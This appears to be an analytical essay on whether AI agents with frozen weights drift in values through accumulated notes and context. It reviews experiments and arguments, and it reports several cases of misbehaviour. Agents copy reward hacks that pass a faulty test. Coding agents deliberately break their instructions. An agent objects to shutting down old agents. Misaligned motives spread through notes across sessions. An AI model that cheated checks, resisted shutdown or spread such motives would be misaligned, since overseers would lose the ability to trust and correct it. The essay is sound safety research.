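Treating code as the counterpart of the genome is not necessarily reassuring. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, imagines a demigod called Ev who designs human beings 100,000 years ago to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, plus innate drives such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food, and tests the design in the Africa of the time. It works well, so she leaves the humans alone and returns in 2025.

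People still have the drives Ev gave them, but much of what they do with those drives would surprise her. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Others take drugs to suppress their appetite, or hormones to avoid having children. Some satisfy their urge to explore, which she meant for the local landscape, by playing video games indoors. Byrnes thinks culture often drifts towards things that trigger innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment did.

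In this analogy Ev stands for the programmers of a future AGI, human learning for its training, and the 100,000 years for a period in which AI systems work things out for themselves without people understanding and approving each step. Even programmers who design the rewards carefully should expect to be surprised by what such systems come to want. Byrnes does not claim that the surprise must be unpleasant. Ev is fictional, so readers can make up goals for her that would leave her either horrified or pleased.

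This is a better analogy than the one between genome and weights, because it allows for learning between the fixed design and the eventual values. But it applies less directly to frozen models, because Ev's humans never stop learning, and Byrnes expects the same of a future AGI. The story also spans thousands of generations, each with new brains. It supports a warning about AI systems that keep learning, or about a long series of new models trained partly on one another's output. Applying it to a single set of frozen weights also requires the claim that stored notes can do what synapses do.

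Byrnes also assumes that 5,000 generations are too few for much genetic evolution. But the ancient DNA described earlier shows that human genes changed measurably in much less than 100,000 years, so the assumption is more realistic for three generations than for 5,000. A more practical difference, which Byrnes calls important, is that developers can test a system in isolation, examine its internal workings and supervise it while it runs, tools that Ev did not use.

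### A settled adult or a newcomer

Like an adult, a deployed model has finished its main period of learning. The panel surveys found that adults' views are mostly settled. If people's views are this stable while their synapses can still change, the views of a model whose weights cannot change might be even more stable.

An AI might try to keep its values from changing. In the comments on Miller's essay, Byrnes notes that human adults cannot edit their innate drives and generally don't try to stop their values from drifting. He also describes an argument, without fully endorsing it, that a highly capable AI with good values would use control over its own reward to preserve those values.

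However, lasting change in adults is more common when something outside them supports it, and a note that an agent rereads in every session could provide that support. Models are also less settled than adults in that their choices can depend on the role a prompt gives them. Pope observes this in GPT models when the prompt tells them they can influence which texts go into their future training data. An agent may keep playing such a role for as long as its memory contains the description.

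The comparison with a newcomer treats each session, rather than the model, as the new arrival. A session doesn't remember earlier ones and learns how things are done from the shared notes, much as a recruit learns the customs of an office. If each session counts as a generation, an agent that starts 20 sessions a day would get through Byrnes's 5,000 generations in 250 days.

Unlike a newborn child, an AI system with fixed weights starts each session with a full set of trained dispositions, and these are the same every time. If the system reads a shared record in each session and adds to it, the record could still change a great deal over the years. How much it changed would depend on whether the system deferred to earlier entries or corrected them.

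A simple model combines the two comparisons. Let *x* be the position on some question that the notes express, and *b* the position the model would take with no notes. Each session gives the notes a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and something in its work, such as users who reward haste, adds a small push *e* in one direction. The position it passes on is

next *x* = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*b* + *e*

If *w* is below 1, the notes settle at *b* + *e* / (1 − *w*). With a push of 1 unit per session, they settle 2 units from the starting position when *w* is 0.5 and 10 units away when *w* is 0.9. If *w* is 1, they move another unit every session and never settle. A model that behaves like a settled adult has a low *w*, and one that behaves like an eager newcomer has a *w* close to 1. When *w* is low, even thousands of sessions produce little change.

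The value of *w* probably differs between models and subjects, and it has to be measured experimentally. It was apparently well above zero in a small test by Tallam. About two thirds of a shift in an agent's behaviour remained after its original self-description was restored, because the agent kept its memory.

The push *e* may also depend partly on the agent. Pope argues that nobody's values withstand every possible input, since enough pain or hunger could make anyone act badly. It matters more whether a person or an AI system steers towards such inputs or away from them. In 2023 Pope thought that ChatGPT arguably had a weak preference against being manipulated, but no way to act on it. An agent that writes its own memory can act on such a preference by leaving out a note that would push later sessions off course.

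## Do AI systems with fixed weights change their values as context and memory build up?

The behaviour of these systems can change a great deal, but none of the main experiments so far clearly shows a model with fixed weights acquiring a new value. In most of them, the model seems to have acquired a new belief, copied an example, misjudged what a user wanted, or put a value from its training above its instructions. When a change lasts beyond the conversation, it is because a stored note was kept.

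### How a frozen model can act differently next week

An agent's behaviour can change without any weight update through a loop of writing and reading:

1. New material enters the context. For example, a user tells a personal assistant that throwing belongings away is always a mistake.
2. The model replies and also writes a note, such as "keeps everything; never suggest discarding".
3. A later session, which has no other record of the conversation, gets the note because the software adds it to the context or because the model searches its notes.
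4. The model's new answer reflects the note. The agent may store that answer too, and later sessions will read it in turn.

The agent's behaviour in session *t* is Bₜ = g(W, Rₜ, Mₜ), where W is again the weights, Rₜ is the request and Mₜ is the notes stored by then. The notes for the next session are Mₜ₊₁ = h(W, Rₜ, Mₜ, Bₜ). W stays the same throughout, but each session's notes depend on what the agent did in earlier sessions.

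Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, used this loop to teach an agent to serve the customers of a simulated bank. The agent attempted 97 tasks four times each and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it learned whether it had succeeded and wrote down a rule for similar cases. With this memory, a frozen Mistral Large model succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory, and 2.6 times as often when it also saw the correct solution after each failure, though some of that larger gain came from looking up answers to tasks it had already seen. Mistral Large also did 22 percentage points better when it read notes written by a different model, Claude Sonnet 5. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they measured skill, not values. Still, their results show that an agent can keep what it learns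 entirely outside its weights, in a form another model can use.

### What deleting the notes undoes

If an operator deletes every note and restores the original instructions, the model receives the same input as on its first day. Its answers may vary, because models usually choose words partly at random, but they vary in the same way as before. A human society cannot be reset this way, because people also store what they learn in their brains.

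A partial reset works less well. In Tallam's small test, described earlier, Tallam undid an edit to the agent's self-description but kept its memories, and about two thirds of a shift towards quick, decisive answers remained. In a follow-up with two other models, the stored notes were 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the test, and the models' answers still didn't return to their original form. GPT-4o mini's shrank from about 1,580 characters to 575, perhaps because the notes were so brief. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of adding any text to the context. This makes a change in a model's answers weak evidence that its character has changed.

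Complete deletion can also be difficult in practice. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on removing it or undoing its effects. Information from a deleted record can survive in a summary the agent made from it. Deleting the agent's notes also doesn't undo the purchases it has made or the messages it has sent. A full wipe destroys everything useful the agent has learned, so operators have a reason to avoid it.

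### Political positions after long reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 political topics, such as gun control and abortion. The models then read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing and answered again. In another condition, the models researched the same writers online and took their own notes. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which their choice of action implied a political position. The table shows how often the models' positions changed.

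| Model | Stated position, after reading | Stated position, after research | Action, after reading | Action, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

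Stated positions moved towards the politics of the text, so these changes were not just random. But some of the changes will be ordinary inconsistency, and the comparison has no group of models that answered twice with nothing in between, which would have measured it. For GPT-5's stated positions, inconsistency can hardly exceed 1.7%, the change measured after research. It could account for much more of the change in actions, because in most of the models actions changed about as much after light research as after reading whole books.

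The models might have revised their beliefs because of the facts and arguments in the books. To test this, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. On a smaller set of ten topics, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts without the 200 most relevant sentences. They conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information. However, reading only those 200 sentences also changed 90% of the answers, so the relevant passages were enough. Grok 4 may have been imitating the outlook and voice of what it had just read more than becoming convinced by it.

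Direct argument had larger effects. In ten-round debates with another model about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 24.9% of the time. GPT-5 changed its stated position more often when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts (72.7%) than when the other model appealed to values (60.8%). This difference suggests that GPT-5 was at least partly revising its beliefs.

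Geng and colleagues asked the final questions right after the reading or debate, while it was still in the context, so they did not measure whether any change lasted. Geng's AIhub summary, *The malleable mind* (2026), describes Grok 4 as "trained" on the conservative texts, but the model's weights did not change.

### Coding agents that abandon their instructions

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an instruction that favoured one value over another, followed by 12 programming tasks. One instruction, for example, was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. In some runs, the existing code contained comments urging the opposite. They also reversed each pair of values and ran every version without the comments as a baseline. Each condition had ten runs.

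GPT-5 mini increasingly disobeyed the instruction to skip the security check, and by the ninth task it disobeyed in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. It never broke an instruction to share users' raw data in runs without comments, but broke it nearly every time when comments appealed to privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, and towards security in one of two tests. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, sometimes giving up privacy for more useful data.

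Most of this drift was towards values that the models probably already had from training. In GPT-5 mini's security test, a separate model found that deliberate violations rose from 0% to 100%, so the agents had not simply forgotten their instructions. Some comments also contained alarming claims, such as that outside auditors had found a serious privacy breach. An agent that believed these claims could act differently without any change in its values.

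The baselines contain a better example of models losing track of an instruction. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 were told to write passwords into the code, and they increasingly failed to do so even when no comments argued against it. The separate model found no sign that they meant to disobey. The study did not test whether any of these changes carried over into a new session.

### Notes about a user that affect other work

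Dabas and colleagues came closer to testing for a lasting standard by checking whether stored notes affected unrelated tasks. They compared agents that had no notes, neutral notes about a user's life, or notes suggesting a trait such as impatience. In one of the 105 scenarios, the notes mentioned that the user skimmed novels, and the agent then chose a quick check instead of a full one before merging a large product catalogue. The notes suggesting a trait worsened 38% to 83% of the critical settings compared with having no notes, depending on the model. Neutral notes worsened 5% to 12%.

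These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues had one model repeatedly rewrite each scenario to produce the largest possible effect on another model. When they swapped notes between scenarios so that the notes no longer shared key words with the task, the effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro was still 85% of its original size, but the effect on GPT-5.4 fell to 41%.

The agents may have been trying to please a user they took to be impatient. Dabas and colleagues found that the notes pushed the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B in the same direction as explicit instructions to act on the trait. The model therefore seems to have mistaken a fact about the user's private life for an instruction about their work. This misreading of what the user wants lasts as long as the note remains.

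*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily, in agents that chose what notes to write. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. In a fresh session, with only its notes carried over, the agent then answered three neutral questions to which the claim might be relevant.

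Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. The 35.6% is the baseline, because a model can side with the claim without having heard it. Agents may have been more likely to save claims they already found plausible, which would exaggerate the effect, but the gap was still 28.4 points among runs of the same task. Saved claims also affected answers to questions on other subjects, where reliance rose from 17.8% to 43.4%.

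In 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim with more authority than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact. In 25%, it left out who had made the claim. In a later session, the agent could then mistake one user's remark for established guidance, although nobody had argued for it further. This would mainly change the agent's beliefs, or what it thinks the user wants.

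Newer models' answers relied on the claim less often. Under one framework, the rate was 70.8% with GPT-5.5 and 15.2% with its successor, GPT-6 Sol. Even in the newest models, a saved claim more than doubled the rate, from 16.8% to 40.8%. Correcting the notes worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. In tests with one model, MiniMax-M3, the rate fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note.

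### Cheating that spreads through a team

In a group, one agent's output can become part of another's context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether cheating spreads this way. Agents had to write programs, which were checked by several tests. One test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents. Each was a session of a model with fixed weights, and about 16,000 used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

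Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Many agents seem to have concluded that cheating was allowed. Among agents with no teammates' work to read, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with only 4 of 68 without that sentence. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still copied the cheat, so imitation probably mattered too. Every honest program had failed, and the cheat gave agents an example that worked.

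The habit partly carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though they could no longer see anyone else's work, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If cheating had become a value for these agents, it should have lasted better.

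The effect still depended on the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Training can evidently produce a model that resists this kind of influence, at least on tasks like these.

### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case involves Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a public apology a few days later, xAI blamed a change to the software that gave Grok its instructions, not the underlying model. For about 16 hours, Grok was under new instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people, and it began to echo extremist users. xAI then removed those instructions.

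xAI had an interest in blaming the instructions, but if its account is right, Grok was imitating the people around it because the company had told it to. Its behaviour did not build up gradually through memory, and it depended on instructions that xAI could delete. This makes the episode a poor example of value drift. It does show how differently the same weights can behave after a change of a few lines of text.

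### What survives a long chain

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes texts passed from model to model 100 times, much as a story passes from one generation to the next. Human readers found the final versions more polished and credible than the originals, but the final versions contained less accurate information and a narrower range of perspectives. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout. The information available to later readers changed, which could affect their judgements without affecting their values.

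*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas and goals could spread through a chain of agents. After two agents talked briefly, the system wiped their contexts, so an idea could survive only in saved files. Some ideas that the researchers designed to spread lasted ten steps with their meaning mostly intact. In one case, an agent that had read saved files about the moral worth of AI systems objected when a user asked for help shutting down some old agents. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an acquired value, because the idea lasted beyond one session and affected how the agent handled a new request.

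Most ideas did not last as well. In one chain, a call for AI rights weakened into a general habit of taking other minds seriously. In another, a claim about American dominance turned into a remark about the computer system the agents ran on. Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, and more capable models tended to resist them. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected the agent almost completely.

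*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises a theory from psychology that helps explain why the ideas faded. When each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts towards what the learners already expect. Suppose every model leans 80% towards view A and 20% towards view B, and each message conveys its writer's view correctly 90% of the time. Each reader combines the message with its own leaning and adopts a view with the resulting probability. If the first writer holds B, the next model has a 37% chance of holding A. That chance rises to 68% after three steps and settles at 80%, the same as if there had been no messages.

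In a system with fixed weights, every session starts with the same leanings, which keep pulling the chain of notes back toward them. This corresponds to a *w* below 1 in the model of notes from the previous section. The pull disappears if agents copy a note word for word instead of interpreting it, which is easy for software but rare in human tradition.

### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that models' small departures from instructions levelled off as a conversation got longer, rather than accumulating as some researchers expect. They tested three fairly small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. In one experiment, the models had to keep to a fixed format and formal tone over eight turns while the requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, the models played customers with a set goal, such as changing a flight.

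At each turn, Dongre and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. A divergence D of zero would mean that the two were identical. D went up and down but did not keep growing. Reminding the models of their goal usually lowered it. To estimate where it would settle, the researchers fitted the equation

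change in D = *a* + *b*D

If *b* is negative, high values of D tend to fall, and D stops changing on average at −*a*/*b*. With *a* = 10 and *b* = −0.5, for example, this level is 20, and a divergence of 30 is expected to fall by 5 at the next turn. For the smallest Llama model, reminders lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6.

A negative *b* is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back, because random variation alone would produce one. An unusually high measurement is normally followed by a lower one. The lack of a rising trend over the whole conversation is better evidence. The models still settled well away from the reference, so a stable level does not mean they followed their instructions closely. Some of that distance may be due only to differences in how models word things.

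Dongre and colleagues measured the loss of relevant context, which they distinguish from a departure from intended values. Their results are therefore good evidence that a model doesn't inevitably lose track of its goal as a conversation goes on, but only indirect evidence about values.

*ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer conversations, using 57 real coding sessions, and compared 23 models on one of them. Even leading models drifted from their usual manner as assistants. A single corrective intervention restored it in nearly every case, and the effect lasted throughout the period tested. This result concerns manner of speaking rather than values, but it too suggests that the original dispositions remain available in the weights.

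These findings are compatible with the large shifts in other experiments. In Geng and colleagues' debates, models' stated positions also changed early and then mostly settled, although their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. GPT-5 mini kept drifting towards security until it broke its instruction every time, but the code comments in that experiment kept pushing it in the same direction. How far a model drifts before settling seems to depend on how strong and persistent the pressure is, and on whether anyone corrects the drift.

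Change that levels off within one conversation may still continue across sessions, because an agent can save a shifted position and start the next session from it. Few experiments have let memory build up long enough to test this. The bank agent's notes accumulated over 388 conversations, but Tablan and colleagues tested only whether the agent had become better at its job.

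## Does the human case show that later drift is a separate risk from faulty training?

The human case shows this only in part. An AI system can go wrong because training left it with unwanted goals (*training-time misalignment*) or because its values changed during use (*post-deployment drift*). Human history contains something like both, but contraception, the human example that writers on AI safety cite most often, is mainly evidence about faulty training.

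With an AI system, developers can in principle distinguish later drift from faulty training. They can take a fresh copy, with no notes from earlier sessions, and test it in the situation where the system misbehaved. If the fresh copy misbehaves too, the fault was already there when training ended. If only the copy with the notes misbehaves, something that happened during use contributed. Nobody can run this test on people, so the human cases are open to more than one reading.

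### Contraception and small families

*Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay in this literature, asks why natural selection, which favours genes that spread, produced brains that would invent condoms. The usual answer is that selection gave people desires, such as the desire for sex, that led to children in the conditions of the time, but never gave them a wish to spread their genes. These desires were *proxies* for reproduction, and effective contraception let people satisfy them without having children. On this reading, people want what they always wanted, and a prehistoric forager might have used the pill if someone had offered it. The fault therefore dates from the "training".

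The other reading is that culture later changed how many children people want. Hanson's *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* describes a version of each reading. Old habits may now misfire, and the nine suggested examples include contraception and pensions that replace children as security in old age. Or cultural evolution may have become too weak to correct harmful norms, which then drift. Hanson asked five language models how much faster a healthy process would correct such misfires. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275, but this is the models' guess, not a measurement.

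The Brazilian soap operas are some evidence that culture contributed to smaller families. Births depended partly on whether an area received Globo, the network that aired the soaps, and contraception alone should not produce that pattern. But Globo's effect was small, so it doesn't show how much of the national decline in births culture caused.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI alignment, argues that people still pursue much the same goals as their ancestors. People want sex, but they also want to have children for their own sake and to look after them, and they have always weighed these desires against others. Foragers, who had to carry infants from camp to camp, kept their families small, sometimes by killing or abandoning newborns. Among the Ache of Paraguay, about a fifth of children died this way. Farmers, whose children could soon work, had many more. Most people still want children.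 In one 2022 study, only 22% neither had nor wanted any.

If Sotala is right, small families are part of the human norm of reaction, meaning that the same evolved desires lead to many children in one environment and few in another, without any change in what people basically care about. Sotala also points out that what selection favours keeps changing. In England it favoured light-coloured moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then light ones again. Developers, by contrast, can keep training an AI towards one goal, so its goals might hold up better in new conditions than ours have. Sotala offers this only as weak evidence.

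However, someone who holds the training-fault reading can accept nearly all of this. If people have the same desires as before but far fewer children, then those desires never included the result that selection favoured. Sotala agrees that a goal can persist after it stops serving the purpose that produced it, and objects only to the claim that a trained AI's behaviour will therefore become unrecognisable.

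*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* defends evolution's record by judging it at the level of the species. Some people try to have as many descendants as they can, and if low fertility became too common, their genes would spread. This may happen eventually, but at the rates of selection measured in Iceland and Britain it would take many generations, and an AI developer can't wait that long for selection to remove failures.

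Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training tells developers little about what an AI will later want. Hanson's (2025) critical review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, gives ice cream and sex with contraception as human tastes that would supposedly have been hard to predict. One commenter, Falk Lieder, replied that they were predictable, because any evolved or trained agent will have rough detectors for useful subgoals, and new stimuli that closely resemble the old ones will set those detectors off. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, answered that this cannot explain poetry, chess or monasticism.

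The human case may include both faulty training and later drift. Before contraception existed, a tester who understood foragers' desires could have predicted that people would use it. Monasticism is a better candidate for drift because it depends on a tradition that took many lifetimes to build, and no test on a single forager would have revealed it.

### How use could change a sound system

Seth Herd's argument for a separate risk, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, starts from ordinary learning. Herd reasons that a conclusion is worth remembering only if it might change what the agent does. Most stored conclusions help an agent pursue the goals it already has, such as by recording which folder a report belongs in. But a few change how it applies those goals, as when a child discovers that lying gets results and behaves quite differently while still wanting the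 same things.

Herd thinks it would be hard to block this kind of learning without also blocking the useful kind. Developers have a strong reason to allow both, because an agent that cannot learn will never pick up the subtleties of a job.

Most of these changes are changes in belief by the definitions used here, but they can also be traced back to training. If developers had given an agent a precise enough idea of whom to help, no later conclusion about animals or AIs would have widened that idea. But nobody can list every belief an agent might form over years of work, so a vague goal could pass any realistic test and cause trouble only later.

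Alex Mallen is more concerned with how a rare motive might become common. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Mallen gives the example of an AI that, in some contexts, dislikes how its developer treats AIs. This usually has little effect, but occasionally the AI writes a note encouraging later sessions to do more for AI welfare. As these notes build up, a passing concern could become a lasting aim. Mallen thinks long-term aims are especially likely to spread because they give a session a reason to pass them on.

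Tests before release could miss such a motive because it appears only in real use, perhaps when someone gives the AI an unusually ambitious task. It might also emerge only after a long series of notes, each building on earlier ones, that would be impractical for testers to reproduce. Mallen therefore warns, in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), against assuming that an AI's motives at release represent its motives later. Mallen considers the spread of such motives during use the most plausible way for AIs in the near future to become consistently hostile to their developers' aims, though still quite unlikely for current ones.

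An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a motive arises by itself in one session in 100,000. Ten thousand test sessions would miss it about 90% of the time, but ten million sessions in use would produce it about 100 times. Let R be the average number of later sessions that pick up the motive from each session that has it. If R is below 1, the expected total is

100 × (1 + R + R² + …) = 100 / (1 − R)

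With R at 0.5 that is 200 sessions out of ten million, and with R at 0.9 it is 1,000. If R is above 1, the motive keeps spreading until there are no more sessions to reach or somebody intervenes. The fact that the motive starts out rare is therefore reassuring only if R is low. In the experiments on chains of agents, most ideas faded, which suggests that R is usually below 1 for now.

Mallen cites Grok's behaviour in July 2025 as a real case of a trait spreading while a model is in use, though xAI blamed the episode on new instructions.

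### The alignment drift hypothesis

Random change might cause drift even without a motive that spreads itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats gradual drift as a separate threat to agents with long-term memory, because the effects of hundreds or thousands of interactions can add up even if no single one looks abnormal. The survey cites simulations by Lam and colleagues, who modelled drift as diffusion, the process by which ink spreads through water. The simulated agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions when nothing actively kept it stable. The survey treats that number as an order-of-magnitude estimate, since real experience may vary much more or less than simulated experience.

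How far an agent with fixed weights drifts depends on how strongly the weights pull it back. Suppose that, in the earlier simple model of notes, each session gives the notes a random push with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If nothing pulls the notes back (*w* = 1), they will typically be about 32 units from their starting point after 1,000 sessions. If *w* is 0.9, they will typically stay about 2.3 units away, however many sessions follow.

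Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), examine a more general claim, the *alignment drift hypothesis*, that an initially aligned AI system "will generally drift into misalignment after a sufficient number of successive modifications". Under the hypothesis, this happens even if developers keep selecting for alignment, provided that their tests are fixed and unreliable. The modifications include further training and changes to memory, so only part of the hypothesis concerns systems with fixed weights.

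The argument borrows from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room cools because there are many more ways for heat to spread through the room than to stay in the pot. Alignment is also a very specific state, so random changes should usually lead away from it. Selecting for alignment counters this drift, as a burner keeps the pot warm, but Clymer and colleagues suggest that selection may eventually stop working. The longer developers rely on the same test, the larger the share of remaining misaligned systems that it cannot catch.

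Clymer and colleagues also raise an objection to this argument. A system that is misaligned and still passes every test is also in a very specific state, so it isn't obvious why random change would lead there. One answer is the *counting argument*, that many different goals would give a system a reason to appear aligned, while few goals are the right ones. This would cause drift only if misaligned systems that pass the tests greatly outnumber aligned ones, a system can move from one group to the other in small steps without failing the tests on the way, and systems tend to end up in the larger group after many steps, wherever they started. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims.

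The claims are about changes to the weights, and it is doubtful that they apply to notes. The same model interprets the notes in every session and may ignore or correct a garbled one. A random change to a note is more likely to make it useless than to give the agent a coherent new goal.

One simulation estimated how fast drift might be in a population of 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent had its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment would be either detectable or undetectable. After each step, the simulation left undetectable misaligned agents in place and replaced detectable ones with aligned agents, whose drift probability and detectability it drew from the current population. The share of aligned agents fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is surprisingly slow.

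Drift slows down because the least stable agents drift early, and many of them are caught. A simplified version without replacements shows the effect. If the agents' drift probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then among those still aligned after *t* steps, the average probability of drifting at the next step is

1 / (*t* + 2)

This is 10% after 8 steps and 1% after 98. In the full simulation, only undetectable agents count as a lasting loss. If they are a small and constant share of the agents that drift, the loss at each step is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, so the total loss grows roughly with the logarithm of *t*. Each doubling of the number of steps then lowers alignment by about the same amount. If a doubling lowers it by 3 percentage points, going from 10 steps to about 10,000 takes ten doublings and lowers it by 30 points.

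The result depends heavily on how many agents are stable at the start. If drift probabilities near zero are rarer (with a density that rises in proportion to the probability), the formula becomes 2 / (*t* + 3), which is nearly twice as high after many steps. Clymer and colleagues also found that when few of the original agents were slow to drift, much more misalignment built up before drift slowed. They conclude that drift could be too slow to matter or could happen very quickly. Their model assumes that no agent drifts back into alignment on its own, which may be wrong for agents whose weights repeatedly shift their notes back towards the starting point.

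They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current agents based on language models. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero should have been likely to show the problem, because its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest, but its written reasoning appears mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like a character from the training text or a behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than a goal that a model had stumbled on. They also cite contrary evidence, including a study in which agents' goals drifted during use and another in which further training on harmless data undid earlier safety training.

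Clymer and colleagues leave the question open for more capable systems. Longer memories and larger populations of agents could speed up drift, but developers could also put more AI labour into preventing it. Newer experiments with fixed weights have found large changes in behaviour but no clear case of a new value, so their judgement still looks reasonable.

### Is later drift a training fault after all?

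How a system responds to experience depends partly on how it was trained. In the cheating experiments, most agents running on one model copied an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A developer whose agent picks up bad habits at work could therefore fairly blame its training.

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that any mind uses its current preferences to decide how to change. People who think hard about what they want would still rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics, so reflection does not bring them closer to what evolution selected for. Similarly, an AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would see no reason to stop wanting that. On this view, later change mostly extends a fault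 that was already there.

But they also give reasons to think use matters. Some people trace their whole outlook to a thought they had on a particular day at the age of five, six or seven, and doubt they would otherwise have had it. People also do not separate means from ends in the way standard decision theory requires. Someone who drives to the shop only for groceries may grow fond of the route after a hundred trips and miss it after moving away. If AI agents are like people in this respect, a habit that begins as a means could become an end, even if training gave them the right goals.

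A developer deciding what to test still has to treat drift as a separate risk. Training determines how readily an agent changes, but what the agent encounters depends on how it is used. Testing it at release doesn't show how it will behave after reading months of its own notes.

Many adults keep their values for decades, which counts against the idea that minds drift by default. Clymer and colleagues make this point by citing their own friends, who have held roughly the same values for many years, sometimes more than a decade. The panel surveys are much better evidence and show the same stability. However, an AI agent that relies on whatever its notes contain may have less stable values than an adult.

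Developers also have more control over AI systems than anyone had over human evolution. They can reset a system, and they choose which models to release. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, argues that even in a ruthless market, selection need not favour selfish systems if the planners doing the selecting want docile and obedient ones. An essay of the same name by Maarten Boudry, which a reader quoted beneath Hanson's review, compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and have made most of them friendly, whereas house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates.

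By this test, a model's weights are domesticated, as dogs are, because people decide which models get copied. An agent's notes are less domesticated, more like cats, because the agent itself often chooses which ones to pass on to later sessions. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AIs which "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

### Would human descendants be any less strange?

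The argument for fearing AI drift is that nobody can predict what a mind will want after further selection or training. Hanson thinks this applies equally to our descendants, so anyone who finds the argument convincing should be just as afraid of future humans.

One answer is that AIs might change much faster, but Hanson replies that human culture should also change fast, and that what matters is how much happens to those living through the change, not how many years it takes. Another answer is that human desires are harder to reshape, but Hanson thinks culture makes people quite pliable too. He also doubts that people can influence AIs only at the start, since people might have a long period in which to respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

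In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson lists three main differences between a sudden AI takeover and the future he expects anyway. The successors would be machines, the change would be faster, and a single dominant AI would be less likely to respect the property of humans it had made obsolete. One reader objected that this leaves out the most important difference, that everyone dies in the takeover.

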